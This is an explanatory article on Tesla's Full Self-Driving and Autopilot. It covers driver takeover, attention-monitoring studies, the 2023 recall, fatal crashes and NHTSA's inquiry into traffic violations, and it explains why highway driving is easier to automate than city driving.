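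Drivers can also have much less time. In a "cut-out", the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. If this happens 90 metres from a stopped car, a driver at 70 mph has about one second before hard braking must begin. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza tested responses to a cut-out after an early takeover request, issued 18 seconds before a potential collision, which at 70 mph would be more than 560 metres away. FSD can't give such an early warning about something its cameras can't yet see, and its late visibility alerts have sometimes left drivers almost no time.

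### When the driver's input is the problem: the crash in Katy

A driver's intervention does not always help. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that self-driving was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had engaged FSD but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

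The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The street ended at a junction, but the car went straight on and hit the house. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still daylight.

According to court documents reported in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), within six seconds the accelerator was fully down, and the car reached 73 mph. At that speed it had almost six times the energy it would have had at the speed limit. The driver never pressed the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving software, said the pedal was still down after the crash.

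The accelerator is a particularly risky way to intervene, because FSD may not brake for obstacles while the driver is pressing it. The override makes sense when the car is slow to start at a green light, but it also takes effect if the driver presses the pedal by mistake or their leg slumps onto it.

Nobody has publicly established which of these it was. The driver reportedly said that he had "passed out", though tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators also found searches on his phone about FSD being "too timid", which suggest that he was impatient with the software but don't show why he accelerated that evening. If he was unconscious, the car registered an override even though he hadn't really taken over.

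Fortune (2026) reported that the NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 15 July, suggested the software was not to blame. The findings are strong evidence that FSD didn't set the car's speed of 70 mph, but much weaker evidence about whether the car could have done more to prevent the crash. As of early December 2026, the NTSB has released no further findings and has not determined the probable cause. NHTSA has also opened a special investigation. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and the woman's family has sued both him and Tesla.

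A car could treat a fully pressed accelerator at the end of a residential street as a probable mistake and limit its speed. This would occasionally deny drivers the full power they need to get out of danger, but they would rarely need to drive towards a house at 73 mph to do so. Automatic Collision Evasion, which Tesla introduced three months later, would not have covered this case because it works only on divided highways.

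## Does monitoring keep drivers attentive?

Monitoring keeps drivers attentive only up to a point. In studies of Tesla's older Autopilot, drivers responded to attention alerts within a few seconds and let fewer of them escalate as the weeks went by. The same drivers also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more. Their cars checked attention through steering torque alone, so the findings apply only loosely to FSD, which mainly uses the cabin camera.

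Watching the road saves time in a takeover, but FSD makes it hard to keep watching because it usually drives well.

### Why watching is harder than driving

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching the machine, and they lose the skill they need to take over because they rarely practise it. They may even need more skill than before, because automation tends to fail in unusual situations.

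Experiments on vigilance, or sustained watching for rare events, support what Bainbridge wrote about watching. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. A road has much more to look at than a dial, so the comparison isn't exact. But the serious software mistakes an FSD driver watches for are far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps.

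Better software makes critical interventions rarer. Electrek's rough estimate for version 15 was one per 50,000 miles, compared with about one per 2,000 miles before. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from six a year to about one every four years. Suppose this driver used to catch 99% of the errors, and so missed 0.06 a year. If the long gaps lower the catch rate to 75%, the driver misses a quarter of 0.24 errors a year, which is also 0.06, so the driver is no safer despite the 25-fold improvement in the software. These catch rates are invented, and attention may fall much less, but complacency can offset much of the benefit of better software.

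The driver's own experience is a poor guide to how much watching FSD needs. If critical errors occur at random, once every M miles on average, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

P = e^(−m/M)

The chance of driving 1,000 miles without an error is 61% if the system averages one error per 2,000 miles, and 98% if it averages one per 50,000. Most people would see no errors in their first 1,000 miles with either version, so they would have little reason to trust one less than the other.

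### What FSD users report

For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months, 15 of whom used it at least 90% of the time. Their trust often grew after the car handled something difficult. One recalled a storm in which they could barely see through the windscreen, but "the car saw everything and drove perfectly". Others said that long trips had become less draining.

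Some participants had also stopped supervising for a while. One had fallen asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another described zoning out so far that "you could not even remember that you're driving". Other accounts fit Bainbridge's point about lost skill. One participant felt nervous on returning to manual driving, and another sometimes switched FSD off "just to stay sharp".

FSD's mistakes kept people alert. One driver, who had crossed the same intersections about a hundred times, said FSD drove them the same way 98 times, then "out of the blue" did something different. That driver never fully trusted it. Others watched more closely after an unexpected manoeuvre, and one said they had to rebuild their trust after each software update. Several preferred to use FSD on highways or on roads where they knew it did well. If small mistakes keep drivers watching, drivers get fewer reminders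 to watch when a version makes fewer mistakes.

Participants found that supervising took a different kind of attention from driving. They had to watch both the traffic and the car's response to it, which one participant compared to having "almost 2 sets of drivers". Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that trust helped people stay calm during a takeover when they could predict the car, but made them less alert when they couldn't.

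The interviews show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers found participants through social media and personal referrals, so the participants probably like FSD more than the average owner does. Drivers also can't report lapses they never noticed. The interviews took place between March and July 2024, when Tesla was still moving from torque checks to the camera, and FSD has changed a great deal since.

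### What drivers look at

Video from inside the car doesn't rely on drivers' memory. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot on free-flowing highways. Glances downwards and at the centre screen rose above 18% immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both changes lasted until just before the drivers switched it off.

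The researchers asked whether attention falls the longer drivers use automation, and found that it dropped at once, which fatigue can't explain. The owners seem to have treated switching Autopilot on as permission to do other things, perhaps because they had learned to trust it on earlier drives. An alert triggered by signs of tiredness would miss this inattention, which can begin in the first minute.

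*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) covers 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on the highway. Before switching it off, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than in manual driving, mostly down or at the centre screen. 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. In manual driving the figure was 4%, according to ScienceAlert.

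Drivers also made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, such as checks of the mirrors and side windows. They didn't make up for the long glances at the screen by looking at the road for longer in between.

The sample covers only planned disengagements, so it does not directly show how well these drivers would have responded to a silent failure. It may understate how much they looked away mid-drive, since the 16 owners in the other study changed their behaviour as they approached disengagement. Both studies concern Autopilot on highways, where a driver can usually look at a screen for two seconds without incident. Drivers using FSD on city streets may well look up more.

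The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, tested drivers in a 2019 Mercedes-Benz C300 with Level 2 assistance. The researchers used a large pink teddy bear in a bright yellow jacket to measure how much the drivers noticed. According to InsideEVs, the results suggested that Level 2 systems can make drivers more aware of their surroundings. This is plausible, because a driver who doesn't have to hold the lane has more attention to spare. But noticing a pink bear is much easier than noticing that your own car hasn't started to brake. The experiment is evidence that attention doesn't have to fall when drivers use these systems, though the Tesla drivers' attention did.

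### How drivers learn the alerts

An earlier IIHS study followed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and ten had lane centring as well. CleanTechnica (2020) reports that the two groups paid equal attention to the road at first, but attention lapsed more as drivers got used to lane centring.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how alerts affect this process. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each driver got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the drivers' faces and hands, the screen and the road.

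The cars had a cabin camera, but Autopilot didn't yet use it to check drivers' attention. If the car detected no movement of the steering wheel, it displayed a silent message and a flashing blue light on the centre screen. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts. About 98% of these ended at the silent first stage, after 3 seconds on average. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout.

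| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the rate of escalated alerts had fallen by 64%, while the rate of first-stage alerts had risen by 26%, to about one every three miles. Mueller and colleagues think the drivers had learned the timing of the alert sequence, so they stopped paying attention more often but for shorter periods, and responded before the car did anything unpleasant.

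The video supports this reading. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

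The total time under alert hardly changed. Multiplying the estimated rates by the estimated durations gives roughly 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. This rough measure of inattention suggests that the alerts did more to break long lapses into short ones than to eliminate them. That could still be safer, because longer lapses carry a higher risk of a crash, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out. But at some point short lapses become so frequent that the attention between them is of little value.

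In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road before the first-stage alert appeared and 56% while it was showing, because they looked at the screen to read it. FSD's first reminder is also a message on a screen, so it may also make an attentive driver look away from the road.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the remaining four. Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds, so they had probably missed the message or not understood it. Individual differences this large are common in the field. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, describes attention during automated driving as varying greatly from person to person. An alert schedule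 that suits the typical driver may do little to prevent lockouts among the few drivers who have most of them.

The study has limits. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all of them were getting used to both the car and Autopilot. The researchers examined behaviour only around alerts, not over whole trips, and couldn't tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts. A month is also too short to show what habits drivers settle into.

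A companion study found a similar pattern with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Over four weeks of driving a Volvo S90, 29 volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used phones and other electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The researchers split the volunteers into three groups by which software updates their cars had. The two groups with older software became more distracted in the second half of the month. The group with the latest attention reminders didn't, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. IIHS had also changed how it recruited people by then, so the effect of the new reminders is unknown.

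David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blames the way these systems define attention. People learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", he says, because that is what the system accepts as attention. FSD's camera encourages drivers to look up, which is a better habit because it gives them at least a chance of seeing a stopped lorry. But drivers can also learn how long they can look away before an alert, and one tester scrolled on a phone for 80 seconds without getting one.

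### How testers rate the safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. Under its criteria, a good system:

- monitors both the driver's gaze and the position of the hands;
- escalates quickly through several types of alert, then slows the car and locks out a driver who doesn't respond;
- makes the driver start or confirm every lane change;
- doesn't resume by itself after a long stop, or when the driver isn't looking at the road;
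- doesn't discourage the driver from steering along with it;
- won't work with the seat belt unfastened, or with emergency braking or lane departure prevention switched off.

IIHS tested 14 systems and rated none of them good. It rated 11 poor, including Autopilot and FSD Beta. Both ran 2023 software from before the recall and before the cabin camera became the main way of monitoring drivers.

Today's FSD would probably do better on monitoring the driver's gaze, but it would still fall short on lane changes because it makes them without the driver's approval. IIHS rates how firmly a design keeps the driver involved, and each decision the car makes alone is one fewer for the driver to think about. Some FSD owners would call the lane-change criterion out of date, and they have a point, since a car that follows a route through a city can hardly ask permission for every move. The ratings don't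 measure crashes, so a poor rating isn't evidence that a car crashes more.

Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, ranked Autopilot seventh of 12 systems in January 2023. It scored each system on performance, ease of use and how well it kept the driver engaged, so a system could make up for weak monitoring by steering well. The ranking also predates the recall.

### The 2023 recall

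The recall resulted from collisions between Teslas and parked emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of these crashes to an engineering analysis. According to Fortune (2022), the agency had found that people were using Autopilot where its capabilities were limited, and that many drivers weren't acting to avoid crashes. NHTSA eventually concluded that Tesla's safeguards for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system with so much control over the car.

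Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added warnings and alerts, along with the one-week suspension for repeated misuse.

Within months NHTSA was reviewing whether the update worked, and its tests with the cabin camera covered gave reason for doubt. CarExpert reports that the agency also found that some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them. CarExpert says this negated the point of the recall. That goes a little far, since the suspension applied to everyone, but the drivers who most need a stricter setting are surely the least likely to choose it.

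Shepardson mentions the recall in his September 2026 report but gives no result of the review, and as of early December no outcome appears to be public. The recall's effect would be hard to judge from crash counts alone, because Tesla keeps changing the driving software as well as the alerts. Video of the kind Mueller and colleagues collected, recorded before and after the update, would show the effect more directly.

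On New Year's Eve 2022, a year before the recall, a Twitter user suggested that people with more than 10,000 miles on FSD Beta should be able to turn off the "steering nag" reminders. Elon Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan". The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was looking into the exchange.

Long experience with FSD is a weak argument for checking a driver less. Experienced users do learn where FSD tends to go wrong, as several of the people whom Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed explained, but they have also had 10,000 miles in which to become complacent. Drivers in the month-long study were taking their hands off the wheel more within a few weeks.

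### Drivers asleep on video

In 2026 NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted that year, and 13 citations that police in California had issued to drivers (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is on. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. NBC also reported that some drivers defeat the monitoring.

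The videos show that people fall asleep, or at least appear to, in moving Teslas, and that the car's warnings don't always prevent it. They don't show how often this happens, because most drivers who nod off aren't filmed and people choose striking clips to post. The 43 videos could represent 430 cases if one sleeping driver in ten ends up in a public video, or 430,000 if one in 10,000 does. Calculating a rate would also require the number of hours people drove with FSD on, and interpreting it would require a comparison with how often people fall asleep while driving manually.

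A growing number of videos is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that more drivers are sleeping, that more people own Teslas, or that more bystanders know to film sleeping drivers. It can also be unclear which system a driver was using. Carscoops describes a clip of a woman nodding off in a Model X on a US highway and notes that she could have been using either FSD or Autopilot. The Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi describes all 43 videos in the NBC collection as appearing to show people asleep, while Popa's account includes other distractions.

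Krishnamoorthi cited the investigation in his September letter to Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, in which he also objected to Tesla's drowsiness message. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the cabin camera when its view is poor, and how many crashes since January 2024 had involved an inattentive or drowsy driver with Autopilot or FSD on. He also asked what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers sleep, play games or watch videos.

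Krishnamoorthi's most useful question was what findings would lead NHTSA to call the monitoring itself a safety defect. Without a standard, such as how soon a car must respond to closed eyes, people repeat the same argument over each new video. He asked for a reply by 30 September, and none appears to be public.

Tesla could probably answer the question about frequency better than anyone. Its cars already count strikeouts, and the company could publish alerts and strikeouts per million miles for each software version. Those figures would miss drivers the camera fails to catch, but they would be far more informative than a collection of videos.

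### Would stricter alerts help?

InsideEVs reports that some Tesla drivers complained of far too many warnings, even when they were fully focused on their surroundings. The older torque system had this problem, since half of its first-stage alerts went to people with a hand on the wheel. Those watching the road would reasonably see the alert as a mistake and learn to clear it without thinking.

This is mainly an argument for more accurate monitoring. A camera that can reliably tell whether a driver is looking at the road or a phone could interrupt attentive drivers less and still allow much less time on the phone. Tesla's critics say a May 2025 update made the monitoring somewhat less strict by scaling back the eye tracking.

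Annoyance may also matter less than Tesla's customers suggest. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which many regular users of Level 2 systems found attention reminders only mildly annoying and minded lockouts much more. That would explain why the 14 drivers became so good at avoiding the later stages while triggering more first-stage alerts. The researchers suggest starting alerts earlier and escalating them faster, to leave less time for other activities, and perhaps adjusting the sequence to the driver's behavior earlier in the trip. They say both ideas still need testing.

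The harder objection is that stricter alerts could make a trip more dangerous when the driver is tired. A drowsy driver who gets fed up with the alerts may switch FSD off and drive manually, and then nothing will keep the car in its lane when their eyes close.

Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many drivers do it. Suppose a trip with a drowsy driver and FSD on has a risk of 1, the same driver steering manually has a risk of 4, and a driver whom the alerts persuade to wake up properly or stop for a rest has a risk of 0.2. If a share p of drowsy drivers switch to manual and the rest wake up or stop, stricter alerts reduce the average risk when:

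4p + 0.2(1 − p) < 1

This holds if fewer than about 21% of them switch to manual driving. If drowsy manual driving is only twice as dangerous as drowsy supervision, the limit rises to 44%. All of these risk figures are invented. Some drivers would also ignore the alerts, which would change the average but not the limit.

The objection is therefore serious, but it is a guess about measurable behaviour. Tesla could presumably work out from its cars' logs how often drivers switch FSD off soon after an attention alert and how many of them then keep driving.

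## Why is highway driving easier to automate than dense city driving?

Highway driving is easier to automate because less happens in each mile. Traffic on each side moves in the same direction, nobody is supposed to walk across it, and most cars will keep doing what they are doing for the next couple of seconds. On a city street, the software also has to deal with oncoming cars, traffic lights, pedestrians, and vans that block much of its view of the pavement. But an uneventful road makes the supervising driver's job harder, and a mistake at 65 mph can do far more damage.

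The difference is greatest on controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions and a median or barrier between opposing traffic. Many American roads with "highway" in their names have traffic lights and driveways, so for the software they are more like city streets.

### What the software has to predict

| Feature | Controlled-access highway | Dense city street | Extra question for the software in the city |
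|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of traffic | One way on each side | Oncoming cars a metre or two away | Will an oncoming car turn across the lane or swing out around something? |
| Crossings | Ramps only | Junctions, driveways, railway crossings | Will cross traffic stop, and is the gap long enough? |
| Signals | Very few | Traffic lights, stop signs, timed speed limits | Which signal applies to this lane, and will others obey theirs? |
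| Pedestrians and cyclists | Rare | Common | Will the person at the kerb wait, step out or turn back? |
| Lane markings | Mostly continuous | Worn, or absent inside junctions | Which path will other drivers take where the lines stop? |
| Hidden areas | Beyond hills, bends and lorries | Behind corners, buses and parked cars | Is anybody there? |
| Parked vehicles | On the shoulder, if at all | Along the kerb, sometimes double-parked | Will a door open, or the car pull out? |
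| Negotiation | Merges and lane changes | Most junctions and narrow streets | Is the other driver giving way? |

The number of possible combinations multiplies with each nearby road user. If four vehicles are near a car on a highway, and each may keep its lane, move left or move right, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations. If a car on a city street has eight road users nearby, including cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and each has four plausible moves, there are 4⁸, or 65,536. That number doubles if a traffic light might change, and doubles again if a van might be hiding a child.

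Counts like these exaggerate the difficulty, because most combinations don't affect the car's path and FSD's network doesn't check them one by one. But the more combinations a street can produce, the more of them will be missing from the recordings used to train the network.

Turning across oncoming traffic also requires precise timing. Suppose a car needs five seconds to turn left across a road, and the nearest oncoming car is 100 metres away. At 40 mph, the oncoming car arrives in 5.6 seconds, just after the turn is finished. At 50 mph, it arrives in 4.5 seconds, and the two cars collide unless one of them brakes. On a highway, misjudging the speed of a car in the next lane by 10 mph usually matters much less, because both cars are moving in the same direction.

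City rules can depend on the time of day as well as the place. In a school zone, the software has to read the sign and work out whether the zone is active. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for a petition filed in September describes an allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is thin, with four reports, no crashes and about 1,000 vehicles covered. In mid-October the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

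Hidden areas are hard because the car has to slow down for someone who may not be there. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph that starts braking hard within 0.2 seconds stops just short of the child. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 17 metres in that time and hits the child before touching the brake. A supervising driver can therefore prevent the collision only by slowing the car before the child appears.

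City driving also requires negotiating with other drivers. At a stop sign with a poor view, people usually roll forward to where they can see and watch what the others do. One Pennsylvania owner, whose complaint appears in *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, says FSD stops at the sign, then creeps forward and may stop again several times. Drivers on the crossing road think the creeping car is about to pull out, and the owner says cars behind have nearly hit it "countless times". This is one annoyed owner's account, but it describes a real difficulty. Other drivers judge what the car will do from how it moves, so the software has to predict how they will interpret each movement.

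### A model of events and errors

A simple model shows how much the number of events matters. Call an event "demanding" if it requires the car to change what it is doing, such as a lorry merging or a pedestrian stepping out. If there are r demanding events per mile, and the software gets a share p of them badly wrong, the average distance between failures is:

D = 1 ÷ (r × p)

The figures below are invented, and the software is equally good in both settings.

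| | Highway | City |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding events per mile | 0.1 | 10 |
| Errors per event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Miles between failures | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Average speed | 65 mph | 20 mph |
| Hours between failures | About 1,540 | 50 |

A driver who covers 6,000 miles a year in each setting would experience six failures a year in the city and one on the highway about every 17 years. To match the highway failure rate per mile, the city software would have to make only one error in a million events. Per hour of driving, the gap is about 31-fold instead of 100-fold, because a car covers fewer miles in an hour in the city.

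The model may overstate the advantage of highways. Demanding highway events are rare, so developers have fewer recordings of them, and the software may handle each one worse. If it got one highway event in 1,000 wrong, it would fail about once every 10,000 miles, and the gap in failures per mile would shrink to tenfold. But a typical city event may be harder than a typical highway one, which would widen the gap again.

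### Fewer failures, but harder ones to catch

A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. It also needs more room to stop. Drivers are predicted to take an average of 2.2 seconds to respond to an urgent problem with a Level 2 system. If the driver responds in that time and then brakes hard, the car stops in about 32 metres from 25 mph and about 116 metres from 65 mph.

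Highways partly make up for this with longer views and bigger gaps between cars. A driver who is looking ahead may see a stopped queue several seconds before having to brake, which is more time than they would have to react to the child behind the van. But this helps only if the driver is looking, and someone who hasn't seen the system fail on a highway in years has little reason to expect a failure.

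Suppose a driver catches 99% of failures in the city and 75% on the highway, the invented rates used earlier for frequent and rare errors. An uncaught failure would then occur every 100,000 miles in the city and every 400,000 miles on the highway. The software fails 100 times less often on the highway, but uncaught failures would be only four times less frequent there. If harm rose in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, each uncaught highway failure would cause 6.8 times as much harm as one in the city, making a highway mile about 1.7 times as dangerous as a city mile.

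Energy is a crude measure of harm and probably overstates the danger of highways here. Two cars going the same way may collide at a difference of only 10 mph, and their occupants have belts and airbags, while a pedestrian hit at 25 mph has no such protection. The calculation does show that a driver can't infer from smooth highway driving that it needs less supervision, but it doesn't establish that supervised highway driving is more dangerous.

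### Tesla's own list of difficult situations

Tesla gives ten examples of situations in which a driver may need to intervene. Four belong mainly to ordinary roads with junctions or mixed traffic:

- pedestrians, cyclists and other road users;
- unprotected turns across fast traffic;
- multi-lane turns;
- narrow roads with oncoming cars or double-parked vehicles.

Sharp curves taken at speed and merges onto busy, fast roads are mostly highway problems. Simultaneous lane changes, objects sticking out from vehicles, debris and construction zones can occur on highways or in cities.

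Slightly more of the list's entries apply to city driving than to highway driving, but counting them is a poor way to compare the two. Pedestrians and debris each get one line, though a driver may pass fifty pedestrians on one city trip and go months without meeting debris. Tesla's broader warnings apply more clearly to city driving. The software may fail to follow traffic controls, choose the proper lane, give priority to emergency vehicles or signal at a roundabout, and most of these tasks arise at junctions.

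### Red lights and wrong-way driving

The best public evidence about FSD's mistakes at junctions comes from PE25012, a preliminary evaluation that NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025. It concerns traffic violations by cars with FSD on and covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the case lists 58 reports. Fourteen involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

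| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one failure, so the rows overlap. In a complaint quoted by Carrier Management, a Houston driver said that the car drove through red lights and stopped at green ones, and that Tesla staff had seen the fault on a test drive.

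In at least some of the six red-light crashes, the car had apparently come to a complete stop and then driven into the junction. This error is especially hard to supervise because a driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good evidence that it recognised the light. If the car then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, it enters a junction 4 metres ahead after two seconds, slightly less than the predicted average driver response time of 2.2 seconds. NHTSA also writes that some cars moved into an opposing lane with "little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene".

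Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the case, says investigators concluded that the fault may lie in the software's decisions, not its recognition of the light, because some cars stopped at the red light before driving through it. NHTSA's opening document doesn't draw that conclusion. A car could stop for a red light and then mistake it for green, or respond to a green arrow meant for another lane, and either would be a recognition error.

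Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Errors that cluster like this don't fit the simple model well. If one junction in 10,000 caused an error every time, the average error rate would still be 1 in 10,000, but a commuter who crossed that junction twice each working day would experience about 500 errors a year, while most people would experience none. A repeatable fault is also easier to find and fix, though the fix at Joppa doesn't show that Tesla has fixed similar junctions elsewhere.

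The NHTSA case supports part of the claim about cities. The agency says the behaviours occur most often at intersections, which controlled-access highways don't have. But it set out to study responses to signals, signs and lane markings, so it was bound to find mostly junction errors, regardless of how FSD performed on highways. It also lacked separate mileage figures for city and highway driving. The reports therefore show how FSD fails in cities, but they can't be used to compare how often it fails there and on highways.

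A single crossing car can make a street difficult even when it isn't crowded. In July 2025, in a crash outside NHTSA's opening count, a Model 3 ran a stop sign where a county road meets a local one in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed the 82-year-old driver of a Honda Civic that was turning left. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's report to the regulator marked driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The public record doesn't show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

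### Where the inquiry stands

By 3 December 2025 the total had reached 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Eighteen of the 22 additional reports were owners' complaints. Publicity about an inquiry can prompt complaints, so the increase doesn't show that FSD was getting worse.

The letter also covers railway crossings. Sina describes a June 2025 case in Pennsylvania where a Tesla with FSD on drove onto the tracks. The people inside got out, and a freight train hit the car a few minutes later.

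For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, covering what the car detected, its planned actions, what it showed the driver and whether it classified the driver as attentive. This is the right question for a Level 2 system because if an attentive driver could have prevented nearly all of the crashes, better monitoring might be enough. If not, Tesla would have to change how the car drives or how early it shows the driver its planned actions.

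Tesla needed more time for several answers. In January NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to supply mileage and usage figures; Sina reports that Tesla had said about 8,313 records needed checking by hand. In early March NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for information on software changes to 13 April. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) set staged deadlines for the crash timelines and the assessments of attentive drivers, with the last part due by 17 April.

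In early September Sina still described the case as a preliminary evaluation. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NHTSA has upgraded it, closed it or sought a recall.

### What owners' interventions could show

Intervention rates per mile, separated by road type, would test the claim more directly. Tesla publishes crash rates by road type but appears not to have published intervention rates that way. NHTSA's request for mileage in PE25012 won't provide them either, because the agency asks Tesla to divide the miles by whether FSD was on and by whether the owner had bought it, subscribed or had a free trial, but not by road type.

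Owners keep their own records, some on volunteer sites such as the FSD Community Tracker. These records can show a sudden change between software versions, but they are unreliable for comparing roads because owners choose where to use FSD. Several owners in the 2024 interviews preferred to use it on highways.

Intervention records can miss FSD's worst city errors because owners choose when to use it. Suppose FSD would make ten serious errors in 1,000 city miles, five of them at a few awkward junctions. An owner who switches it off before those junctions records only five interventions and loses very few miles, so the software looks almost twice as good as it is.

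Drivers also take over when the car does something that isn't necessarily dangerous, such as hesitating at a green light, picking a slow lane or embarrassing them in front of the person behind. They have many more occasions to do this on city streets, which makes city driving look worse. Owners also have to judge for themselves whether an intervention was "critical", often after braking too early to find out what the car would have done.

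A fair comparison would test the same software on highways and in dense cities, using routes chosen in advance and trained drivers who follow a written rule for when to intervene. Reviewers could then replay the recordings and estimate what would have happened without the driver. Until someone publishes such a study, the demands of the two kinds of road give good reason to think highway driving is easier to automate, but any estimate of how much easier is a guess.

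### Where highways stop being simple

Highways have their own difficult cases, and most of them bring back something that highway design usually removes.

Merging onto a highway requires drivers to negotiate with each other, as they do in the city. Cars travelling two seconds apart at 65 mph have about 58 metres between them. A car that merges into the middle of that gap has about 27 metres, or 0.9 seconds, in front and behind. It also has to reach a similar speed before the ramp ends, and it may fit comfortably only if the driver behind slows slightly.

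Roadworks can bring almost all the difficulties of city driving to a highway at once. Temporary lines may cross old ones that are still visible, lanes may shift towards oncoming traffic, and people may be working on foot beside the cars. Maps may also be out of date. The software may have to handle these conditions at nearly highway speed.

Debris is difficult at highway speed mainly because the car has to detect it from far away. To avoid an object by braking alone, the driver in the earlier example would have to notice it 116 metres away at 65 mph, or 32 metres away at 25 mph. If a camera records 50 pixels per degree, a figure chosen for illustration, an object half a metre wide would be about 12 pixels wide at 116 metres and 45 at 32 metres. The software also has to decide from those 12 pixels whether the object is a plastic bag or a piece of metal, since braking hard for a bag is itself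 dangerous.

Stopped vehicles are common in a city but rare in the traffic lanes of a highway, where most stationary objects are signs, barriers and bridges beside or above the road. The software may therefore have been trained on few examples of a car stopped in a highway lane, and the approaching car closes on it at full speed. Earlier Autopilot crashes, including those into parked emergency vehicles, show that this weakness in handling stopped vehicles can matter on roads that otherwise suit automation.

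A Tesla can also become the stopped vehicle. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, two Teslas came to a complete stop on freeways before fatal crashes, reportedly with Autopilot active. A stopped car poses much the same danger to the driver behind whether it braked for an imaginary obstacle or stopped because its own driver was unresponsive.

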